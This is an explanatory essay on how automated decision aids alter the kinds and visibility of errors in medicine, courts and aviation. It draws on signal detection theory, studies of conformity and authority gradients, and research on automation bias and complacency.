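# How automation changes error patterns in high-stakes human decisions

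## What kinds of error can a human and a machine make together?

Automated decision aids are programs that help people make decisions where a mistake can lead to a death or the loss of someone's liberty. A radiologist reads a mammogram with software that marks suspicious spots. A judge sets bail with a risk score in the file, and an air-defence crew watches radar tracks that a program has labelled friendly or hostile. Many of these programs provide *decision support*, which means they give a person a prediction, a warning or a recommendation and leave the decision to that person. Others check a decision a person has already made, or act on their own while a person watches.

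People in high-stakes jobs made mistakes long before the software arrived, and weak evidence was only one cause. A nurse who sees a surgeon's slip may keep quiet because of the surgeon's rank. A judge may detain a harmless defendant because a release that goes wrong makes the news. Comparing how many mistakes people make with and without a machine shows only part of its effect, because two arrangements with the same number of errors can harm different people and leave different evidence of the errors.

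### False alarms, misses and the threshold

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a type of yes-or-no decision that recurs across professions. Someone must judge from uncertain evidence whether, for example, a patient has cancer, a person will commit violence, a suitcase contains explosives, or an approaching plane means to attack a ship.

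A yes-or-no answer can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive*, or false alarm, means acting on something that is not there, such as by biopsying healthy tissue. A *false negative*, or miss, means overlooking something that is there. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a decision-maker catches, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases they clear.

Errors occur because the evidence for the two kinds of case overlaps. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure in the eye. In their simplified picture, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 can come from either, so a doctor who has only the pressure reading will make mistakes wherever she draws the line. That line is the *decision threshold*, the amount of evidence a person requires before acting. As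 Swets (1992) puts it in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, the threshold converts evidence that is a matter of degree into a yes or a no.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In another illustration from Swets and colleagues, radiologists order further tests whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5 percent. They catch 80 of every 100 cancers, but also order tests for 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2 percent without getting any better at reading mammograms, they catch 95 of every 100 cancers but order tests for 50 of every 100 healthy women.

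When the evidence or the reader improves, true and harmless cases overlap less and are easier to tell apart. The reader can then miss fewer true cases at the same rate of false alarms, or raise fewer false alarms at the same rate of misses. Researchers separate ability from threshold with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of true cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged, for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves a reader along the curve, while better ability raises the whole curve. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfection. An area of 0.75 means that a radiologist shown one scan with cancer and one without will pick out the cancer 75 percent of the time.

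*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for baseball umpires. An umpire may become less willing to call a borderline pitch a strike without getting any better at seeing where pitches go. The paper follows signal detection theory, the source of the ROC curve, in calling this ability "sensitivity". In medicine, however, sensitivity means the share of true cases caught, which changes whenever the threshold does.

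Where the threshold ought to lie depends on how common the condition is and on what each outcome is worth. Swets and colleagues give a formula for the threshold with the best average payoff:

S = [P(absent) / P(present)] × [(benefit of a correct clearance + cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a correct detection + cost of a miss)]

P(absent) and P(present) are the shares of cases without and with the condition. S is how many times more probable the evidence must be in a true case than in a harmless one before the person should act. If harmless cases are twice as common as true ones and all benefits and harms are equal, S is 2, which is fairly strict. If the two kinds of case are equally common but being right about a true case matters twice as much, S is 1/2, and the person should act even on evidence that somewhat favors a harmless case. Some programs output only a yes or a no, using a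 threshold that reflects someone else's judgment of how bad a miss is. Swets and colleagues object that this threshold often goes unexplained.

### The same total with a different mix

The numbers in this example are invented. Readers examine 1,000 scans, first without software and then with it. Of these scans, 100 show disease and 900 do not.

| | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Sensitivity | Specificity |
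|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided readers | 20 | 90 | 110 | 80% | 90% |
| Aided readers | 10 | 100 | 110 | 90% | 89% |

The software leaves the total number of errors at 110, but it cuts misses from 20 to 10 and raises false alarms from 90 to 100. Ten more patients learn of their disease, and ten more healthy people go through needless tests. If a miss does ten times the harm of a false alarm, the unaided readers cause 290 units of harm (20 × 10 + 90) and the aided readers cause 200 (10 × 10 + 100). If the disease grows slowly and the follow-up is risky surgery, a false alarm might instead do twice the harm of a miss. The unaided readers would then cause slightly less harm, at 200 units against 210.

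The total also doesn't reflect an improvement in the readers' ability. Textbooks often assume that the evidence from diseased and healthy scans follows two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, unaided readers who simply lowered their threshold until they caught 90 of the 100 diseased scans would raise 180 false alarms. The aided readers raise 100, so they must be better at telling the cases apart, and they have used all of that improvement to catch more disease.

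The comparison changes again when the disease is rarer. If only 10 of 1,000 people are ill, readers with the same sensitivity and specificity as before would make 2 misses and 99 false alarms without the software, and 1 miss and 110 false alarms with it. Total errors now rise with the software, from 101 to 111.

### Bias and noise

Counts for a whole group of readers do not show whether the readers agree with one another. *Bias* is error in one direction, such as prison sentences that are too long on average. *Noise* is variation in different judges' decisions on the same case.

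Suppose four years is the right sentence for an offence and five judges would give 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 years. Their average is five, so the bias is one year. The average squared error is 3, which is the sum of the squared bias, 1, and the noise, 2, where noise is the variance of the sentences around their average.

If all five judges now follow a program that recommends five years, the noise vanishes and the average squared error falls from 3 to 1. The bias stays the same, and the one judge who had the right answer now has the wrong one. The judges' errors have also become *correlated*, since all five make the same mistake on the same case, and they no longer disagree in a way that could alert anyone to a problem.

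Noise is easier to measure than bias. A researcher can hand the same file to several judges and compare their answers without knowing which answer is right. Measuring bias requires a correct answer to compare against, and people may not agree on the correct prison sentence.

### Errors that come from the machine

The machine causes only some of an aided reader's errors. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A *commission error* is acting on a machine's wrong advice. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that links both to *automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. The US Food and Drug Administration makes the same distinction for clinicians in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on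 which medical software it regulates.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* examines errors made with prescribing software. A doctor makes an omission error by signing a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared, and a commission error by withholding a suitable drug because of a false alert.

"Omission error" and "commission error" describe how an error came about, whereas "false positive" and "false negative" describe the result. An omission error produces a false negative, while a commission error can produce either result, because the wrong advice may be a false warning or a false all-clear. The two types can be hard to separate in practice, since a tired doctor may miss a problem whether the screen is blank or wrongly shows a green tick.

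A fall in total misses can conceal omission errors. In the scan example, misses fall from 20 to 10. Perhaps the software helped readers catch 14 diseased scans they would have missed alone, but they missed 4 others they would have caught alone because the software did not flag them. Those 4 are omission errors, and nobody can identify them without knowing what the same readers would have done unaided.

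### Four arrangements

*Advice before the decision* means that software shows its output and a person then decides. For example, a doctor might see a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor can misjudge the patient or make a mistaken *override*, a decision that departs from the software's recommendation. Somebody may also have typed in a wrong value earlier. If the software makes an error, it affects the decision when the doctor follows the recommendation. The doctor's ability to catch the error depends partly on time and information. The FDA exempts decision support from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation. In the agency's view, software for urgent decisions fails that condition because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review.

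In *machine review after the decision*, the human decides first and the machine then checks the decision. For example, a doctor orders a test, and software warns that it duplicates an earlier one. A human error in the original decision remains if the software misses it or the doctor dismisses the warning. A machine error reaches the final decision when it overturns a correct choice or confirms a wrong one.

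Review may also cover only some decisions. In 2026 Major League Baseball adopted a system in which the umpire calls each pitch and the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge the call. Cameras then track the pitch to produce a final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one whenever a challenge fails. As Lee and colleagues point out, umpires therefore judge every pitch but are corrected only on the calls that players challenge.

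In *machine triage*, software sorts the cases first, and its output determines which ones people examine, how soon, or how closely. People can err in judging the cases that reach them and in choosing the cut-off for sorting. When the software sets aside a case that needed attention, no person checks that error. Suppose that a program clears 600 of the 1,000 invented scans and that 5 of those 600 show disease. Readers can then catch at most 95 of the 100 diseased scans. If they catch 90 percent of the diseased scans that reach them, the combined sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 percent.

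An *autonomous system under supervision* acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. One example is an air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles unless an operator stops it. A machine error takes effect if the operator misses it or notices it too late. People cause errors when the operator stops a correct action, or when the limits they set for the system beforehand are wrong. The operator has to spot rare failures in work that she does not do herself and gets little practice at.

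People often say a system has a *human in the loop* when a person must approve, or can stop, what the machine proposes. The term covers both a doctor who confirms each order without time pressure and an operator who has seconds to press a button, so readers can infer little from the term alone about how many machine errors get through.

Any of these arrangements also needs a rule about whose alarm counts. Suppose a reader and a program each examine scans from 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. Each catches 80 percent of the diseased scans and wrongly flags 10 percent of the healthy ones, and their errors are independent. If an alarm from either is enough to recall a patient, they miss 4 diseased scans and recall 171 healthy people. If both must agree, they miss 36 diseased scans and recall 9 healthy people. Requiring agreement therefore cuts the total from 175 errors to 45 but multiplies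 the misses by nine. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because the same blurred image can mislead both the reader and the program, and a reader who has already seen the program's output is no longer judging independently.

### Kind, visibility and reliability

The *kind* of an error depends on its result and its source. The result is either a false positive or a false negative. The source includes whether the error comes from a consistent bias or from noise, and whether the person would have made it without the machine. A program can change the kinds of error that occur without changing the total number, as in the scan example.

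An error is *visible* to the extent that someone can later discover it. A laboratory can expose a false alarm about a tumour by examining the biopsy. A missed tumour may come to light only years later, when the patient falls ill. If a judge wrongly detains a defendant, the defendant has no chance to show that he would have stayed out of trouble. Researchers call this gap in the record *selective labels*.

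*Reliability* is how dependably people catch errors before they do harm. It includes the share of errors they catch and whether that share drops late in a shift, on an unusual case, or after the machine has been right many times in a row. It depends as much on how the work is arranged as on the person. A radiologist might catch nine in ten of a colleague's errors when she reads each scan afresh, but far fewer of a program's errors if she sees its answer before the scan.

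## How does social pressure cause errors when people decide without a machine?

A person who checks a colleague's work can overlook a mistake partly because other people's opinions have influenced what she believes about the case. She can also see the mistake and let it pass, partly because of their rank or the prospect of their anger. A fair comparison of decisions with and without software needs a baseline that includes the errors people already cause one another to make.

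### Believing others and going along with them

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth in length, a question with an easy answer. Each group had only one real participant. The others were secretly working for Asch, and on most rounds they all named the same wrong line aloud before the participant answered. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's 123 participants answered wrongly on 36.8 percent of those rounds. Students who judged the lines alone made fewer than one error each on average.

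*Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that about 68 percent of the answers on those rounds were independent. The paper criticizes how psychologists often retell the results, as a story about how easily people give in. About three quarters of participants yielded at least once, and the rest never did.

The participants who yielded could have had two different reasons. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) distinguished them in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Under *informational influence*, a person accepts what others report as evidence about reality. Under *normative influence*, a person conforms to what others expect. A junior doctor who thinks "the consultant has seen a hundred of these" is responding to information, while one who thinks "she will be furious if I object" is responding to a norm. The two often occur together, but a person can also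 say something she doesn't believe, or believe an opponent she has no wish to please.

Deutsch and Gerard tested the distinction on 101 students in New York. Each student judged 36 sets of lines, and on 24 of them the other participants appeared to give the same wrong answer. Some students sat in a room with three of the experimenters' assistants. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and saw lights that supposedly showed the other participants' answers. The experimenters told another set of students behind partitions that they belonged to a group, and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. In some versions, students wrote down their own answer before learning the others' answers.

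| Situation | Average number of wrong answers copied from the others, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 |
| Anonymous | 5.9 |
| Anonymous, in a group competing for a prize | 12.5 |
| Face to face, own answer written down first | 1.7 |
| Anonymous, own answer written down first | 1.4 |

Anonymity removed only about a sixth of the copied errors. Much of the remainder probably came from informational influence, although some students did not realize they were anonymous. The prize more than doubled the errors, even though it rewarded accuracy. Seven of the 15 students competing for it mentioned an obligation to the others, and none of the anonymous students outside a group did. Deutsch and Gerard therefore attributed the increase to normative influence. The students may also have assumed that teammates competing for a prize were looking more carefully, which would make the increase partly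 informational.

Writing an answer down first protected students the most. A private note on an erasable pad, wiped clean after each round, also helped, but less than a lasting record. Students who used the pad in the anonymous setting copied 3.9 errors on average.

Deutsch and Gerard also remarked that a measuring or computing machine can influence people much as another person's judgment can. Someone who trusts an instrument may doubt her own eyes when its reading differs from what she sees. But she has little reason to fear disapproval from an instrument, so they regarded this influence as informational and hardly normative.

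People rely on others more when they are unsure. Students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment copied slightly more errors when the experimenters removed the lines before asking for an answer. Students who began with this harder series also copied more errors overall than those who began with the easier one (5.7 versus 4.1), perhaps because giving in once made it easier to give in again.

People can conform even when they have a reason to answer correctly. Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's experiment with 210 participants in Bern and found that people answered wrongly 33 percent of the time when the group was wrong. When they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the figure fell to 25 percent. They also describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues (1996) in which a chance to win $20 for accuracy roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. That study had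 only 90 participants across four conditions, so the reversal is tentative. But difficult cases are common in hospitals and courts, and someone who badly wants to be right about one has a good reason to look at what others think.

### Rank in the operating theatre

An *authority gradient* is a difference in rank that makes a junior person reluctant to challenge a senior one. Suppose a trainee notices 90 percent of her supervisor's dangerous mistakes but challenges only a third of those. She can stop at most 30 percent of the mistakes. Even if she noticed every mistake, she could stop at most a third of them if she still challenged only a third.

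Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, tested the effect of social pressure in a simulated operation with 49 trainee anaesthetists at two Canadian universities. The patient was a Jehovah's Witness who had refused blood transfusions under any circumstances. When the patient began to bleed heavily, an actor playing a senior anaesthetist told the trainee to give blood. The trainees believed he was a new consultant they would soon work with, and most of them gave the blood.

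The researchers randomly assigned trainees to a team that behaved either hierarchically or informally, but the team's style made no difference to how strongly the typical trainee objected. Seniority did matter, with final-year trainees making effective challenges while second-year trainees typically asked an isolated question or stated a concern without pursuing it. In interviews afterwards, one trainee who had hung the bag of blood maintained that he hadn't really "given" it, because someone else had made the decision. Another cared most that no regulator could ever hold him ultimately responsible.

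The experiment is evidence of silence about an error only if the trainees thought the order was wrong. Dolenska (2013), in *Consent in Jehovah's Witnesses*, objected that under British law a refusal of life-saving treatment binds doctors only if the patient put it in writing before a witness and stated that it applies even at the risk of death. Without such a document, the consultant's order might have been lawful. Nethercott, in a letter on the same page, thought doctors could also reasonably disagree about the ethics.

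In Bould, Sutherland and colleagues' *In reply* (2015), the researchers told a later critic that Canadian law was clear, that both universities taught trainees that such a transfusion is battery, and that every participant except one who had misheard the case knew that giving blood was wrong. This is a good answer but an incomplete one, because the trainees reported knowing this after the researchers had revealed the purpose of the exercise, and some may have remembered being more certain than they were.

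In a simulation by Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), reported in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, an actor playing a doctor kept trying to insert a breathing tube while the oxygen level of the patient, a mannequin, fell. Of the 59 paramedic and respiratory therapy students, 21 did not directly challenge him.

The 21 students who did not challenge the doctor averaged four questions or suggestions and read the oxygen level aloud five times, compared with three of each for those who did. One told him that 74 percent was "a little low". Judging from the videos, Violato and colleagues concluded that every student had recognised the danger. Many kept reporting the facts in the hope that the doctor would draw the conclusion himself.

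The actor could also tell students that the outcome was ultimately his responsibility. All 21 students who never challenged him heard this, and some almost stopped taking part afterwards. But 28 of the students who did challenge him had heard it too, and two of them replied that the patient was their responsibility as well. The actor didn't choose at random which students heard the line, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed.

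In half of the simulations, the researchers had an actor play the patient's distraught sister to overload the students' attention. Contrary to their expectations, 17 of 20 respiratory therapy students challenged the doctor when she was there, and only 6 of 20 did when she was not. Her distress may have put social pressure on the students to speak up, by making silence feel as uncomfortable as confrontation.

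Trainees may fail to challenge a senior's errors effectively even when the senior is friendly. In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) gave 34 trainees a simulated airway emergency in which a consultant made clearly wrong decisions and the trainees had four chances to object. The consultant was strict and dismissive with some trainees and open and inclusive with others. The median score for a trainee's strongest challenge was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 times in 100. With so few trainees, Friedman and colleagues could easily have missed a modest benefit. They can say with more confidence that the consultant's open manner during a single emergency was not enough to make trainees challenge him effectively.

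Training people to challenge their superiors has had mixed results. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, found that trainees taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than trainees given general teamwork training. Taylor and colleagues (2024) nonetheless describe such efforts as largely unsuccessful, partly because the training puts the burden on junior staff and neglects the leader's part in making it safe to object. Violato and colleagues had half their students write beforehand about the harm obedience can cause, and this had no effect on who spoke up.

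The best-known evidence from a real hospital is *An Experimental Study of Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966). Hofling and colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone 22 nurses on their wards and order them to give 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and the hospital's rules forbade giving drugs in such circumstances. All but one of the nurses would have given the overdose if the researchers had not stopped them.

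Blind obedience is too simple an explanation for this result, though the result is often cited as proof of it. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* notes that only about half of the nurses who complied had noticed the excessive dose. Those nurses assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe, which is informational influence. The other half did not check the label, so they did not know there was an error to challenge.

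Rank and Jacobson (1977) failed to replicate the result. In their study, the nurses knew the drug, the order came in the name of a real doctor at the hospital, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Because several conditions changed at once, it is unclear which mattered most. Still, the two studies suggest that people resist authority better when they know enough to explain what is wrong.

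Hostility can also make people worse at the task itself. In *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*, Riskin, Erez and colleagues (2015) ran a randomised trial with 24 Israeli teams who treated a simulated premature baby with a dangerous bowel disease. A supposed foreign expert made either neutral remarks or rude ones unrelated to the team's performance. Judges who did not know which remarks a team had heard scored the insulted teams lower on diagnosis (2.6 against 3.2) and procedures (2.8 against 3.3). Those teams also shared less information and asked for less help. In signal detection terms, they became worse at telling what was wrong with the patient, which is more than a shift in their threshold.

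All of these medical results except the two telephone studies come from simulations. Participants may have obeyed more readily because no patient could be hurt, or challenged more readily because the senior doctor had no power over their careers. Sydor and colleagues tried to reduce the second effect by telling trainees that they would meet the consultant again. None of the experiments shows how often such errors reach real patients.

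### When one kind of error brings more blame

Sometimes the pressure comes from the public rather than a superior. A judge can expect headlines after wrongly releasing a defendant, but seldom after detaining one needlessly. A needless detention is hard to prove because no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem.

An invented example shows how this unequal blame moves the decision threshold. Suppose a wrong release does 3 units of harm to society and a needless detention does 2. Detention then does less expected harm than release when the chance of a new crime is above 40 percent, the point at which the two harms are equal (0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2). If a wrong release also does 5 units of damage to the judge's reputation, he counts it as 8 units of harm, and his threshold drops to 20 percent (0.2 × 8 = 0.8 × 2).

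If a judge releases 100 defendants who each have a 30 percent chance of committing a crime, 30 of them offend and society suffers 90 units of harm. If he detains them all, he locks up 70 people needlessly, which does 140 units of harm. Detention is worse for society, but the judge still prefers it because he counts the harm from releasing them as 240 units. He may read every file correctly and be honest about the risk, but still make the wrong decision because of how much risk he can accept.

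Elections offer a way to test this because they make public blame more damaging at predictable times. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, argued that voters know little about most sentences and notice one that is too lenient more readily than one that is too harsh. They therefore expected judges who want to stay in office to become harsher as an election approaches. They found this pattern in 22,095 criminal cases in Pennsylvania from the 1990s, and attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 additional years of imprisonment to it, or roughly 30 to 45 days per case.

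Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, found a similar cycle in Washington State. Sentences for serious crimes were about 10 percent longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning. Much of the increase came from judges choosing to sentence above the state's guideline range, which they did about 50 percent more often by the end of the cycle.

Neither study shows which sentences were correct. Perhaps judges are too lenient in years when voters pay little attention, and an election corrects them. But if two people commit the same offence and one gets a longer sentence because an election is near, at least one of the sentences is wrong. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, found cycles in some American states but not in others, so a result from Pennsylvania or Washington can't be generalized to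 all elected judges.

Evidence on social pressure in security work is thin. The best-documented case is the American intelligence agencies' false conclusion in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In 2005, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgments. But it found that analysts worked in a climate that discouraged doubts about the prevailing view, and that they had in effect come to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Their threshold for reporting a threat was therefore very low.

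A year earlier, the same agencies had failed to prevent the attacks of September 2001, so they may have feared another miss more than a false alarm. The commission's report can't establish this, because it examined a failure after the fact and had no comparable group of analysts working without the pressure.

The closest experiment with police officers tested fear of pain rather than blame. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) had 36 officers respond to suspects on video who either drew a gun or surrendered. When a device could fire plastic pellets back at them, the officers became more inclined to shoot and shot at surrendering suspects more often. The threat shifted their errors towards false positives, but this provides little evidence of how officers respond to pressure from their commanders or the press.

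### Expectations that reach the expert first

Courts treat forensic examiners' conclusions about fingerprints or DNA as separate evidence about a suspect. But examiners often learn what investigators believe before finishing their own work.

In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five experienced fingerprint experts who didn't know they were in an experiment. Each received a pair of prints that he had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague described the pair as the notorious one that the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, then asked the expert to ignore this and judge the prints alone. Three experts said the prints did not match, one said he couldn't decide, and one repeated his original answer.

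The experiment tested only five experts and had no comparison group who saw their old prints again without a story. Experts sometimes reverse their earlier decisions even without misleading context, as some did in another 2006 experiment by Dror and Charlton. Some of the changes in the Madrid experiment may therefore have been noise, although four out of five is a lot.

In *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) gave 17 analysts data from a DNA mixture in a real gang rape case without telling them about the investigation. The original analysts, who knew about the case, had concluded that one suspect could not be excluded as a contributor. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and 4 called the data inconclusive. The original analysts' knowledge of the case is a likely but unproven explanation for the difference, because they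 may also have differed from the 17 in training or laboratory rules.

These examiners had no need to fear anyone. A detective's confidence is some evidence that a suspect is guilty, and an examiner who takes it into account might be right more often. The harm comes later, when the jury hears from the detective and the examiner as though they had reached the same conclusion independently, and so counts the detective's suspicion twice.

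### Agreement that hides what people know

Social pressure tends to push errors in a consistent direction, such as toward accepting the senior doctor's plan or the investigator's theory, or toward keeping an offender locked up because the public fears his release. Adding more people who face the same pressure therefore doesn't cancel the errors out. These errors are also hard to detect afterward, because the record looks the same whether a person kept a doubt to herself or had none.

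*Speaking up* (Srivastava, 2013) describes a patient who died after surgery. Two physicians later discovered that both had privately doubted he was fit for the operation, but neither had spoken up. Suppose three doctors, one senior and two junior, each have a 70 percent chance of recognising that a patient is unfit. If they judge independently and any one of them can halt the operation, they fail to stop it in about 3 percent of such cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the juniors always defer to the senior, they fail in 30 percent. After a failure of either kind, the patient's file would list three doctors who raised no objection.

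## Why do people follow a machine's bad advice and reject its good advice?

People go along with a machine's mistakes, even though they have less reason to keep their doubts to themselves when working with something that has no rank and can't take offence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured how often this happens by comparing people's errors in a flight simulation with and without a computer that monitored the instruments for them.

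### A monitoring aid that sometimes fails

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, describes how 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target. They also had to watch a set of gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. The students faced 100 of these events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each. Half of them had a monitoring aid that told them when an event had occurred and what to do.

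The aid was right about 88 of the events. It gave no instruction for six others, and for the remaining six it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Students could check the aid just by looking at another part of the screen.

| Events | Number | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
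|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave a correct prompt | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 6 (implied by the totals) | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

When the aid did not flag an event, the students who had it missed 41 percent of the events, while the students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. The extra misses are omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors by following 65 percent of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

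Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated these results as a warning about the design of modern cockpits. Overall, though, students with the aid made fewer errors, about 11 in 100 events compared with about 16 for students without it. But more than half of the aided students' errors occurred in the 12 events where the aid failed, which the unaided students handled almost perfectly. The aid prevented many ordinary slips but added a smaller number of errors that the students would not have made alone.

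The students underrated the aid. It was 94 percent reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but they put both figures at about 82 percent. They tended to obey fewer wrong instructions if they thought the aid gave more of them, and to obey more if they felt it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map. However, the students answered these questions after the experiment, so some may have given answers that explained what they had just done.

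In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the task alone or in pairs. In each pair, the second student shared the monitoring while also doing multiplication problems. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students who worked alone.

### Attention, trust and contrary evidence

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains such errors mainly by where people direct their attention. A person with several tasks can't watch everything, so she watches whatever seems to need it. When a machine takes over one of the tasks and does it well, checking the machine almost never turns up a problem, so she gives more of her attention to the other tasks. The longer nothing goes wrong, the more reasonable this seems. If the machine then fails without an alarm, she isn't looking at the instrument that would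 show it. If it gives a wrong instruction, she may act on it before checking.

Researchers call this reduced watchfulness *complacency* and measure it by how many of a system's failures people miss compared with people who do the same task by hand. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. Volunteers whose system's reliability stayed constant missed far more of its failures than those whose system's reliability alternated between high and low. When watching the gauges was their only task, volunteers caught nearly all of the failures.

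Competition between tasks can't explain every case of automation bias. In a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera found the bias among people who had only one task, such as interpreting a heart trace with a computer's help. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a 2025 review of 35 experiments, Romeo and Conti conclude from such evidence that mental load matters more than the number of tasks. The harder a machine's answer is to verify, the more likely people are to accept it without checking. A doctor reading one heart trace has no other task competing for attention, but would have to interpret the whole trace again to check the computer's answer properly.

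Other researchers put more weight on *overtrust*, which means trusting a machine more than its performance justifies. Someone who overtrusts a machine may understand the contrary evidence and still decide that the machine is right. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses this difference to separate two forms of the bias. In *weak automation bias*, a person follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available. In *strong automation bias*, she knows of the contrary evidence and sets it aside.

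They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as misplaced deference. Neither label applies if the person had no practical way to get the evidence. An analyst whose employer gives him seconds to approve each recommendation may let errors through, but the fault lies with the time limit because he had no real chance to check.

The students' missed events look like the weak form. The gauges were easy to read, and students who had to rely on them missed almost nothing, so the students with the aid had probably stopped looking at the gauges. Overtrust is a poor explanation, because these students believed the gauges were perfect and the aid was wrong nearly a fifth of the time. If they had consciously compared the two, they should have followed the gauges.

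Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) as evidence of the strong form. Participants saw another player's record, judged how likely that player was to cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Of those who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6 percent cooperated without advice, while 44 percent did when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. The same recommendation from a human expert had no significant effect. These participants had reached the opposite judgment before they saw the advice, so they can't simply have failed to look at the record. They may have thought the AI had information they lacked, which would make following it less foolish than it appears.

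In most other experiments, the two forms are hard to tell apart. Parasuraman and Manzey point out that a person can look at a contrary reading without taking it in, much as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and still pull out. A record of where people looked, or which screens they opened, can therefore suggest that they knew about evidence they never registered. The distinction matters because a reason to look might help operators who don't check, while those who check and still defer need a better idea of when the machine fails.

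### Why a more reliable machine can be harder to check

According to the attention account, people check a machine less carefully because it is usually right, so improving the machine can make them worse at catching the errors that remain. Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in factories and other industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, explain that by an irony she meant a solution that makes the problem it addresses bigger.

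Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable. They then leave people the part nobody has managed to automate, which is usually watching the system and taking over when something abnormal happens. Bainbridge argued that people do both badly. Research on vigilance had found that even motivated people can't keep watching a source for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Operators who seldom control the process by hand also lose the skill to do so, and then need it when the process is behaving strangely. She concluded that a more advanced system may depend more on its operator.

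A more accurate machine can let more errors through if its operator becomes less attentive. In an invented example, an old machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and its operator catches 8, so 2 get through. A new machine makes only 4 errors in the same number of cases. If the operator catches just 1 of them, 3 get through, but if she catches 3, only 1 does. In this example, the share of errors she catches can fall from 80% to 50% before the new machine does net harm.

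Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments to study the effects of automating more of a task. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out. Its *degree of automation* rises as it does more of these things and does them more independently. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better and had less work while the machine functioned, but when it failed they performed worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The damage was greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action.

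When a display reads "pressure is falling in the left engine," the pilot has to work out what to do, and in doing so she may notice that another instrument conflicts with the display. A display that reads "shut down the left engine" lets her skip that work. The pooled experiments support this explanation, but they can't show that highly automated systems are worse on balance, because that depends on how often the systems fail in use, and experimenters choose how many failures to include.

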